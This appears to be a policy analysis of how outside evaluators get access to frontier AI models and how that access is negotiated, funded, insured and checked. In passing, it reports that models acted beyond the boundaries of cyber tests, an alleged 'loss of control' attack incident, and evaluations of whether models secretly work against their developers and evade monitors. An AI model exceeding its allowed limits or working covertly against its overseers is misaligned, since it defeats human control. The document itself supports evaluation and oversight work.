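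Early evaluators had little of this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 from when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. According to the statement, the center would need to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further on data the center chose) before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR added that it had no formal arrangement with any developer that guaranteed access. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

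How much access an evaluator needs depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes assessments that apply independent methods from "confirmatory" ones, which check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise describes outside assessments as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them. An evaluator can do some confirmatory work without access to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, much of the evidence was already in the public version, including the results of capability tests and alignment audits. But a reviewer who sees only the evidence a developer cites can't tell what the developer left out.

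### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators often use terms like "deep access" without defining them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers more exact terms. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time, and divides model access into three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the ability to change them during a test. The three proposed access levels (AL) build on one another.

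| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it with safeguards on or off, read its reasoning, try checkpoints | Topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether it has obvious dangers |
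| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probability of each token | Also test methods and the settings for tools | At least 20 business days | More reliably, how capable it is and how well its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal activity | Also full test reports, transcripts and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Most accurately, the limit of its abilities and whether the developer's reported results are right |

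Token probabilities are useful because they let an evaluator calculate something that would otherwise take thousands of attempts to observe. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer of n tokens is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of that token given the ones before it. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, then P = 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. To have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, an evaluator with black-box access would need about 28,600 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the figure from a single pass. A behaviour that rare still matters in a model that answers millions of questions a day. The calculation covers only one exact wording, though, so evaluators have to combine it with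 ordinary sampling.

The evidence for white-box access comes from models that anyone can download. Researchers who examined the insides of such models found harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. But Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model, so the size of the benefit for the most capable systems was unknown.

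Their levels of access to information range from a bare assurance to full records. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This took OpenAI little effort and revealed no secrets, but METR had to take the company's word. Transcripts would have let METR check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator short of time can get a precise result from fewer samples if it can see token probabilities. But such substitution has narrow limits, because a hidden behaviour that shows up only in a model's internals won't appear in any document about the training data. Short deadlines also make other kinds of access less useful, since evaluators can't read a thousand pages of test records in a week. Outside evaluators of Claude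 Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which is less than even this lowest level of access.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think AL2 is already "clearly within reach" of frontier developers. They match each level to one of the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently, so a company that offered less than AL2 would not obviously be in breach.

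### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some things from evaluators. A model without safeguards is the most dangerous version to lose control of, and evaluators don't always contain it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents where models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests, some of which use lowered safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

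Giving evaluators deeper access makes trade secrets harder to protect. Researchers have shown that outsiders can infer details of a model's design from token probabilities. An evaluator who works with several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Helping evaluators takes time from the people developers can least spare. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, two Anthropic employees collected data, did analysis and met frequently with METR's team. METR believed they were the two people who knew most about measuring this speedup, according to thezvi.

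Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing other industries' methods for reducing these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface. It can issue accounts that expire, log what each account does, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. Appointing one liaison saves staff time, and using standard terms reduces negotiation. Evaluators can also help protect confidential information. METR, for example, sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

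Charnock and colleagues infer that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already choose to undergo outside assessments that no law requires. That doesn't quite follow, because companies that accept a week of queries have shown only that they find that much access worthwhile. They might decide differently about full access to a model's internals.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) that an evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy, and that existing methods do particularly badly at protecting the evaluator's. If an evaluator sends secret test questions to a developer's servers, the developer can record them and train its next model on them, which would spoil the test. Embedding makes this harder to avoid,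 because the evaluator may work on the developer's computers.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest cryptography and special hardware as a solution. A secure enclave, for example, is a sealed area of a computer where the test could run on the model without either party seeing the other's material. But enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Until then, evaluators mostly depend on the developer's contractual promise not to read or reuse their tests.

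### How Anthropic's pledge became a contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that urged companies to slow the advance of AI and to embed outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would do this regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Altman said evaluators would get "employee-like access".

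Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in private, both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A bar on individuals would cause few problems, but a bar on whole organisations could leave a developer without METR, one of the few organisations that can do this work.

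Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all its discussions. It said that it left conclusions and publication to evaluators it already knew, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it asked only for the removal of confidential information, not for approval of full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

By October more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which asks that evaluators get broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions, as Reuters reported.

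Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees got desks, company computers and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really depends on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six are separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

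Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. METR is in the highest tier, and Anthropic can't veto what it publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

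This ladder gives new evaluators a way to earn trust, but it gives the weakest rights to the evaluators least able to resist pressure. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models, 30 of which have a serious problem, and detect 24 of the 30. If developers block those 24 reports, the public sees 76 favourable ones. Readers who know that all 100 evaluations took place can infer that something was wrong with the other 24 models. To other readers, those models look untested. Announcing every evaluation when it starts would prevent much of the harm from an approval rule and cost almost nothing. Anthropic did announce that SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report.

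Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. He told Global Security Mag that six people who have to read an employee's share of documents and also design their own tests will mostly struggle to keep up.

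The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face supports this. METR and Redwood Research had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

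### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares them to METR's agreement with Anthropic, using details from Reuters, thezvi, ITPro and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Scope | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Internal tools and staff, except for three listed categories | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
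| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information |
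| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | Nothing public about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unspecified | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some lessons public |

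Critics quickly said that this was not what Altman had promised. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had wanted to study internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. That same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

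Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concluded that the assessments were not truly independent. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which doesn't specify how much access evaluators should get.

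The critics are right about the promise, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would find it hard to do the job. But the agreements are generous in some respects by the standards of January 2026. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and Apollo will have around 80. Goodfire will study the internals of closed models, which Charnock and colleagues listed as something no outside evaluator had done. OpenAI is giving outsiders unusually deep access, but only to a few things it has chosen.

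The two companies also have opposite defaults. At Anthropic, METR may see anything outside three listed categories, while OpenAI's evaluators may see only what their agreements list. If a monitoring record mentions an earlier failure in another team, an evaluator at Anthropic can ask that team about it, while one at OpenAI may have to request wider access, which tells the company what the evaluator is looking for and gives it a chance to refuse. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property. These are fair reasons, but a company could interpret any of them broadly enough to withhold an embarrassing document.

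Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

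### Three dismissals

OpenAI's rules on contact with staff drew more suspicion because it had dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to thezvi, all three were closely involved with the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of the investigators.

OpenAI attributes the three departures to breaches of its policies on sensitive information, while two of the three people who left attribute them to their communication with outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said evaluators were still bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week Balesni left. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

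Both accounts could describe the same events. An employee may break a confidentiality policy by giving an evaluator a document that helps explain an incident, and outsiders can't judge whether the policy was reasonable or the penalty fair without knowing what the employee shared. Whatever the facts, people still at OpenAI have a reason to say less to evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a manager's decision would probably keep quiet.

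A developer could reduce this fear by listing in writing what staff may never share and promising not to punish them for sharing anything else with an approved evaluator. Anthropic's three excluded categories come close to such a list. OpenAI could also let evaluators hold some interviews without telling managers who took part, as METR's request for private interviews implies. OpenAI would then have to rely on the evaluators' own confidentiality agreements to prevent leaks.

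### What redaction removes

Readers can lose important evidence when a developer can redact a report without narrow limits, as happened with METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and withheld information as too sensitive in only a few cases. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. According to thezvi, METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

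METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Readers can check part of this against benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. They can't check METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress within a year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR disclosed its level of access, said that Anthropic had redacted material and indicated which findings depended on that material, so readers can see where they have to trust METR.

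The narrower rules for METR's embedded team may change this less than hoped, because estimating how fast AI research is accelerating depends on details of compute and training that Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive. A more promising remedy could be for a developer to agree that whenever it redacts evidence behind a conclusion, the evaluator will send the full version to a government body such as AISI. That body would then state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. Failing that, thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

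Evaluators may also soften a report themselves. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but ended up making three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged to Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls. That worry would largely disappear if the law, rather than the developer, decided who investigates, whereas rules about redaction would not address it.

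### Researchers nobody invited

Most people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. Academics, journalists and hobbyists use ordinary accounts, which a developer can suspend if they test its safeguards, because its terms of service usually forbid what such tests involve. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep the company from favouring sympathetic researchers, universities or another trusted body could vet applicants, or the company could offer a transparent appeals process.

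Companies worry that someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. A legal safe harbour alone gives such a person little, since it wouldn't prevent prosecution. A technical safe harbour is riskier because a company that can't suspend the account has to let that person keep asking, so vetting matters. But vetting also excludes people, such as an anonymous hobbyist who finds a serious fault but has no university to vouch for them.

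The EU's Code of Practice has adopted part of the idea. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to models so they can monitor them after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators avoid harm and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This deadline is clearer than anything in OpenAI's November agreements as described so far, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria.

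American researchers have less to rely on. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, which a copyright exemption would not change. American researchers who want to test a released model without an invitation therefore depend on each developer's policy, which the developer can change.

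## Prizes, insurance, purchasing rules and academic credit

A developer that is free to refuse evaluators may still welcome them if a good result brings cheaper insurance, protection in court or a public contract. Money and prestige can also motivate people to build tests, which no law can force them to do.

### Prizes and grants

The best-known prize in AI, the ARC Prize, pays people to solve a test, not to build one. The ARC Prize Foundation writes puzzles and small games that are easy for people but hard for machines, and it offered $2 million in prizes for 2026 (ARC Prize, 2026). According to *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, $700,000 of this would go to the first eligible AI agent to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. If nobody wins the money, it carries over to the next year.

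Such contests attract many entrants. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the winners received $25,000 for a score of 24%. The size of the prize may matter less than expected. A 2020 contest on the first version of the puzzles drew 913 teams with $20,000, and the 2024 contest drew 1,430 with more than $1 million. The number of teams grew only about 1.6 times when the prize money grew at least fiftyfold, though the larger sum may also have drawn better teams or more work from each.

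The rules exclude most of the models that matter for safety. ARC Prize explains that entrants must publish their code and run it without internet access, so nobody can enter a model that its developer offers only online. OpenAI could not have claimed the prize with GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, despite its high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models scored 0.26% on the benchmark when it launched in March 2026. By November, Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

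The Institute for Progress's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) argues that once developers widely use a benchmark, models get better at it. It gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from under 2% to 25% within months of its launch in 2024. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Such progress is welcome in mathematics, but a public contest to top a leaderboard in pathogen design would be dangerous because it would speed up progress there too. For dangerous capabilities, prizes should go to the people who write the tests.

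Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, had a $500,000 prize pool and about a thousand contributors, an average of $500 each. Its full cost was much higher. Another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 hours of work, worth nearly $1 million. IFP therefore proposes that the US government budget $5 million for each new test. A one-year pilot would commission five tests and cost $50 million, half of it for staff, workshops and outside experts. IFP's proposed office would focus on scientific goals, such as predicting which drugs will succeed in clinical trials, but a government could commission tests for danger in the same way.

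Competitors for a prize pay their own costs. If ten equally good teams each spend $1 million building a test to compete for a $2 million prize, each can expect to win back an average of $200,000, so only rich organisations and enthusiasts will enter.

Grants avoid this by paying in advance. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $200,000 to $5 million per project for work on capability evaluation in a call that was due to close in April 2025. It wanted tests so hard that a high score would be strong evidence of a serious danger, probably with tasks that take world-class experts days. Its previous call, in November 2023, had funded several benchmarks that the British and American government institutes soon used on unreleased models. But some were already becoming too easy. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached human level or better in two of five categories on LAB-Bench,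 a biology benchmark.

The weakness of a grant is that the funder pays for a promising proposal even if the test turns out badly. The funder could hold back part of the money until an evaluator unconnected with the authors has used the test on a new model.

### A bounty on each new model

Even a very good test is useful only if someone runs it on the model in question. In a short note, the software engineer Andrey Breslav (2023) outlined a way to fund the testing of each model. Before releasing a model, its developer would open it to competing evaluators and pay for a bounty proportional to the cost of training. Breslav hoped that this would create many businesses that make their living by finding faults, and that competition would improve their methods. The bounty pool would "decay", but he doesn't explain how or give a rate.

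Take a model that cost $1 billion to train and a bounty rate of 1%, which makes a pool of $10 million. Suppose the competition lasts four weeks and each confirmed serious fault pays 20% of whatever is left. After n faults, evaluators have received

paid = $10 million × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The first fault found earns $2 million, the second earns $1.6 million, and five faults cost $6.7 million in total. Each finding lowers the reward for the next, which gives evaluators a reason to hurry.

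This pool would mostly reward quick attacks. A team that spends $50,000 on breaking the safeguards and has a one-in-five chance of the first award would win $400,000 on average. A study of whether the model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work would cost $1.4 million, the earlier estimate for a thorough outside assessment. If it had a 30% chance of revealing a serious danger, it would earn only $600,000 on average even at the highest reward, so nobody would run it for the money. A study that found the model harmless would earn nothing, although a developer needs to know that too.

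The competition would also miss faults that take more than four weeks to find or that show up only in the company's internal records, and it would start too late to prevent harm from internal use. Several teams might spend money finding the same fault. Giving many competitors an unreleased model is riskier than giving it to six vetted evaluators, and Breslav still listed protecting developers' intellectual property as work to be done. If efficiency triples every year, an equally dangerous model will carry a bounty of only $1.1 million two years later, so tying the bounty to training cost has the same flaw as setting legal thresholds by computing power.

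A mixed scheme would work better. The developer could spend $4.2 million of the pool on three commissioned assessments, paid for regardless of what they find, and leave $5.8 million for bounties. Someone other than the developer would have to judge which faults are serious, since the developer would save money by calling them trivial. Anthropic's bug bounty already covers the kind of testing that bounties suit best.

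### What an insurer could demand

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now certify cars, medical devices and many other products.

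Insurers have a reason to demand testing because they pay for the damage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), they can charge riskier clients more, leave clients to pay the first part of any loss, monitor their behaviour, and refuse cover or payment if they neglect agreed precautions. But insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, because someone else bears the loss (moral hazard). It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because market pressure already discourages many of the faults that hurt customers.

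Suppose a developer wants $2 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the yearly chance of a total loss at 1%. The yearly premium has to be at least $20 million (0.01 × $2 billion). If a good evaluation and the resulting repairs convinced the insurer that the chance was only 0.5%, the premium could fall by $10 million. That is more than three times the $2.8 million that two assessments a year would cost, but a small fraction of the $260 million that Anthropic might lose by holding back a model for four weeks. An insurer could therefore persuade a developer to buy tests much more easily than to delay a release until the results are in.

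Insurers would also struggle to set the discount, because a fault in a widely used model could cause losses around the world at once, and nobody has a long record of such losses. A boiler insurer, by contrast, can learn from many separate accidents. Koivula and Tlaie regard the systemic and global nature of AI risk as the main difficulty with premium discounts, and conclude that laws must first assign responsibility for harm clearly.

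Insurance has failed to make companies safer in other industries. Trout cites insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, and others that encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialised insurer, perhaps jointly owned, and none could insure itself through its own subsidiary. This resembles the boiler owners' association, except that the boiler owners joined voluntarily. They had their own breweries and factories to protect, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection with the developer.

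Pressure could also come from a developer's business customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes growing concern that AI risks go well beyond what insurers considered when they wrote most companies' policies. If a bank learned that its policy didn't cover losses caused by an AI model, it would have a financial reason to choose a model that had passed an audit. This incentive is useful only if audits distinguish safer models from riskier ones.

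### Protection in court

Developers have little need for insurance if nobody can successfully sue them. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer that expects to pay for harm has more reason to find and fix faults, but also more reason to avoid creating a record of faults it didn't fix. Liability will therefore encourage testing more reliably if courts treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

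Another incentive, which several states have considered, is to give companies some protection from lawsuits in exchange for volunteering for certification by an independent verification organisation, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The amount of protection varies widely. The table compares the pilot in Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) with three versions of a California bill, based on California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

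| Measure | What a verified company gets when someone sues over injury or damage | What removes the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes that it took reasonable care | Evidence to the contrary |
| California SB 813, as enacted in September 2026 | No defence or presumption | Does not apply |
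| Connecticut HB 5222 | It can present the verification as evidence | Recklessness, misleading the verifier or skipping required corrections |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity discourages care and forces injured people to absorb losses that weren't their fault. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and $5 million of precautions would cut that to $30 million. A developer that can be sued takes the precautions and saves $15 million overall, while an immune developer saves $5 million by skipping them, unless its certificate requires them. The public's safety would then depend on how strict the certifier was. The first version of the bill had certifiers audit their own independence, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

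Connecticut offers much less protection, which answers most of this objection. A jury can still find a verified company careless. The verification counts only in private lawsuits, not in cases brought by the state, and only for the specific harms it covered. A company verified for data privacy, for example, couldn't use it after its chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice. Fathom (2026) nonetheless called the pilot "the proof of concept the country has been waiting for".

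The benefit may be too small to attract many companies. A developer could probably offer a good outside evaluation as evidence of care without this law, so the law would add little except certainty that the court will admit the evaluation. Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031, and officials must assess it by the end of 2028, including how much industry took part. California's final law offers no legal reward at all, so it may attract even fewer companies.

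SB 3444, an Illinois bill considered in spring 2026, would have reduced AI developers' liability without requiring any evaluation. A developer that published detailed safety plans would not have been liable for catastrophes, such as $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Reducing liability for catastrophes is a bad idea because developers can't pay more than their assets, so they already have too little financial reason to prevent the largest losses.

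### Conditions on public money

Governments that pay for AI can ask for test results in return. By February 2026, the IndiaAI Mission had selected 12 companies and consortia to build models with public support, including computing power. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) looked for their published scores in eight areas, including coding and Indian languages, and found none for ten of the 12. Sarvam AI had published the most scores, but it did best on older tests that leading models have nearly mastered. Its largest model scored 90.6 on one of these, MMLU, but 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. In six of the eight areas, the only available scores were those reported by developers, for both Indian and foreign models.

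Agarwal and Jain see a reasonable case for requiring organisations that receive substantial public computing power to report their scores on a regularly updated list of tests. The organisations would also have to disclose how they ran the tests, have outside evaluators carry out at least some of them, and repeat them as their models change. India could enforce this by supplying computing time in instalments and withholding the last tenth until the results are reported. The condition should apply only once an organisation has a model to test, since some of the ten organisations may not have released one yet. The proposal covers tests of ability, but the same condition could be extended to safety tests. Cybersecurity is one of four areas in which none of the Indian models surveyed had a published score.

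A subsidy gives a government power over a start-up that needs chips, but very little over OpenAI. Purchasing conditions can reach larger companies, but they have little influence there too. If Anthropic refused a condition and lost a government contract worth $200 million a year, it would lose about 26 hours of revenue. Some frontier developers don't sell to governments at all, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, and demand from insurers, investors and business customers may not make up for that.

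Governments would have more influence if all their agencies, and large private buyers too, required the same evaluation. Central government would have to set the rule for agencies, because individual agencies, like commercial buyers, will mostly want to know how well a model does their own work.

### Credit for researchers

Researchers work partly for reputation, and in AI they have mostly earned it by building systems. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They found that people undervalued data work compared with model work, although 92% of those interviewed had run into later problems caused by poor data. This is only indirect evidence about evaluation, but evaluation is similar to data work in that both are slow and, when done well, bring attention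 to other people's models.

IFP adds that academics tend to choose specialised tasks that suit publication, and that pressure to report positive results leads them to compare new methods with outdated ones. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous may be valuable to a regulator but hard to publish. Building a test is also a lot of work for one researcher. The 3,000 hours spent on TheAgentCompany equal about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and models may master a test like that before its author next applies for a job.

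Conferences have made some evaluation work easier to publish. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where a paper can be accepted without a new model or algorithm. A university can still value such a paper less when it hires.

Publication also suits ordinary benchmarks better than tests for danger, because evaluators need to keep the best questions secret. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to keep a representative set of questions private and to measure how differently models did on the private and published sets. An author can then publish the method and some examples while the rest of the test stays useful. For tests that must stay entirely secret, a government institute could publish whose work it uses and on how many models, and hiring committees could treat this record much as they treat citations.

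## Checking that the evaluations are rigorous

A law that requires two assessments a year will produce two reports, even if no one learns anything from them. Funders can easily count reports, but they need expertise to tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the test failed to detect it. Kalkar and colleagues fear that as more money flows into evaluation, it could become a commodity, with firms working through short checklists.

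Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A test finds the ability with probability s if the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

P = 0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.8)

P falls to 2.4% with a good test (s = 0.9), but only to 15% with a poor one (s = 0.3). Five poor tests that miss for unrelated reasons would lower it to 4%. But if all five miss because the evaluators gave the model bad tools, P stays at 15%, even though the funder has paid for five tests.

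### Five things to ask for

| Quality | An evaluation that lacks it | What a funder or regulator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures what it claims to | An evaluator uses a multiple-choice biology quiz to claim that a model couldn't help a novice grow a virus | Evidence that models with low scores also fail at the real task |
| Elicitation is strong enough | The model gets one attempt and no tools, though an attacker would have hundreds of attempts and good tools | The tools, number of attempts and computing budget, with scores at several budgets |
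| The report states its uncertainty | The report gives a success rate of 0% after ten attempts | The range of success rates that fit the result |
| Others can repeat the work | The evaluator kept the scores but deleted the transcripts | Transcripts, code and the exact version of the model |
| The report says what nobody could test | The developer withheld its monitoring logs, and the report doesn't mention them | A list of unanswered questions, with reasons |

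High benchmark scores can be a poor guide to practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Tests for danger can instead understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing a stand-in task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to do the dangerous one. For example, a model that fails a test of writing new attack code could still break into a company with a stolen password.

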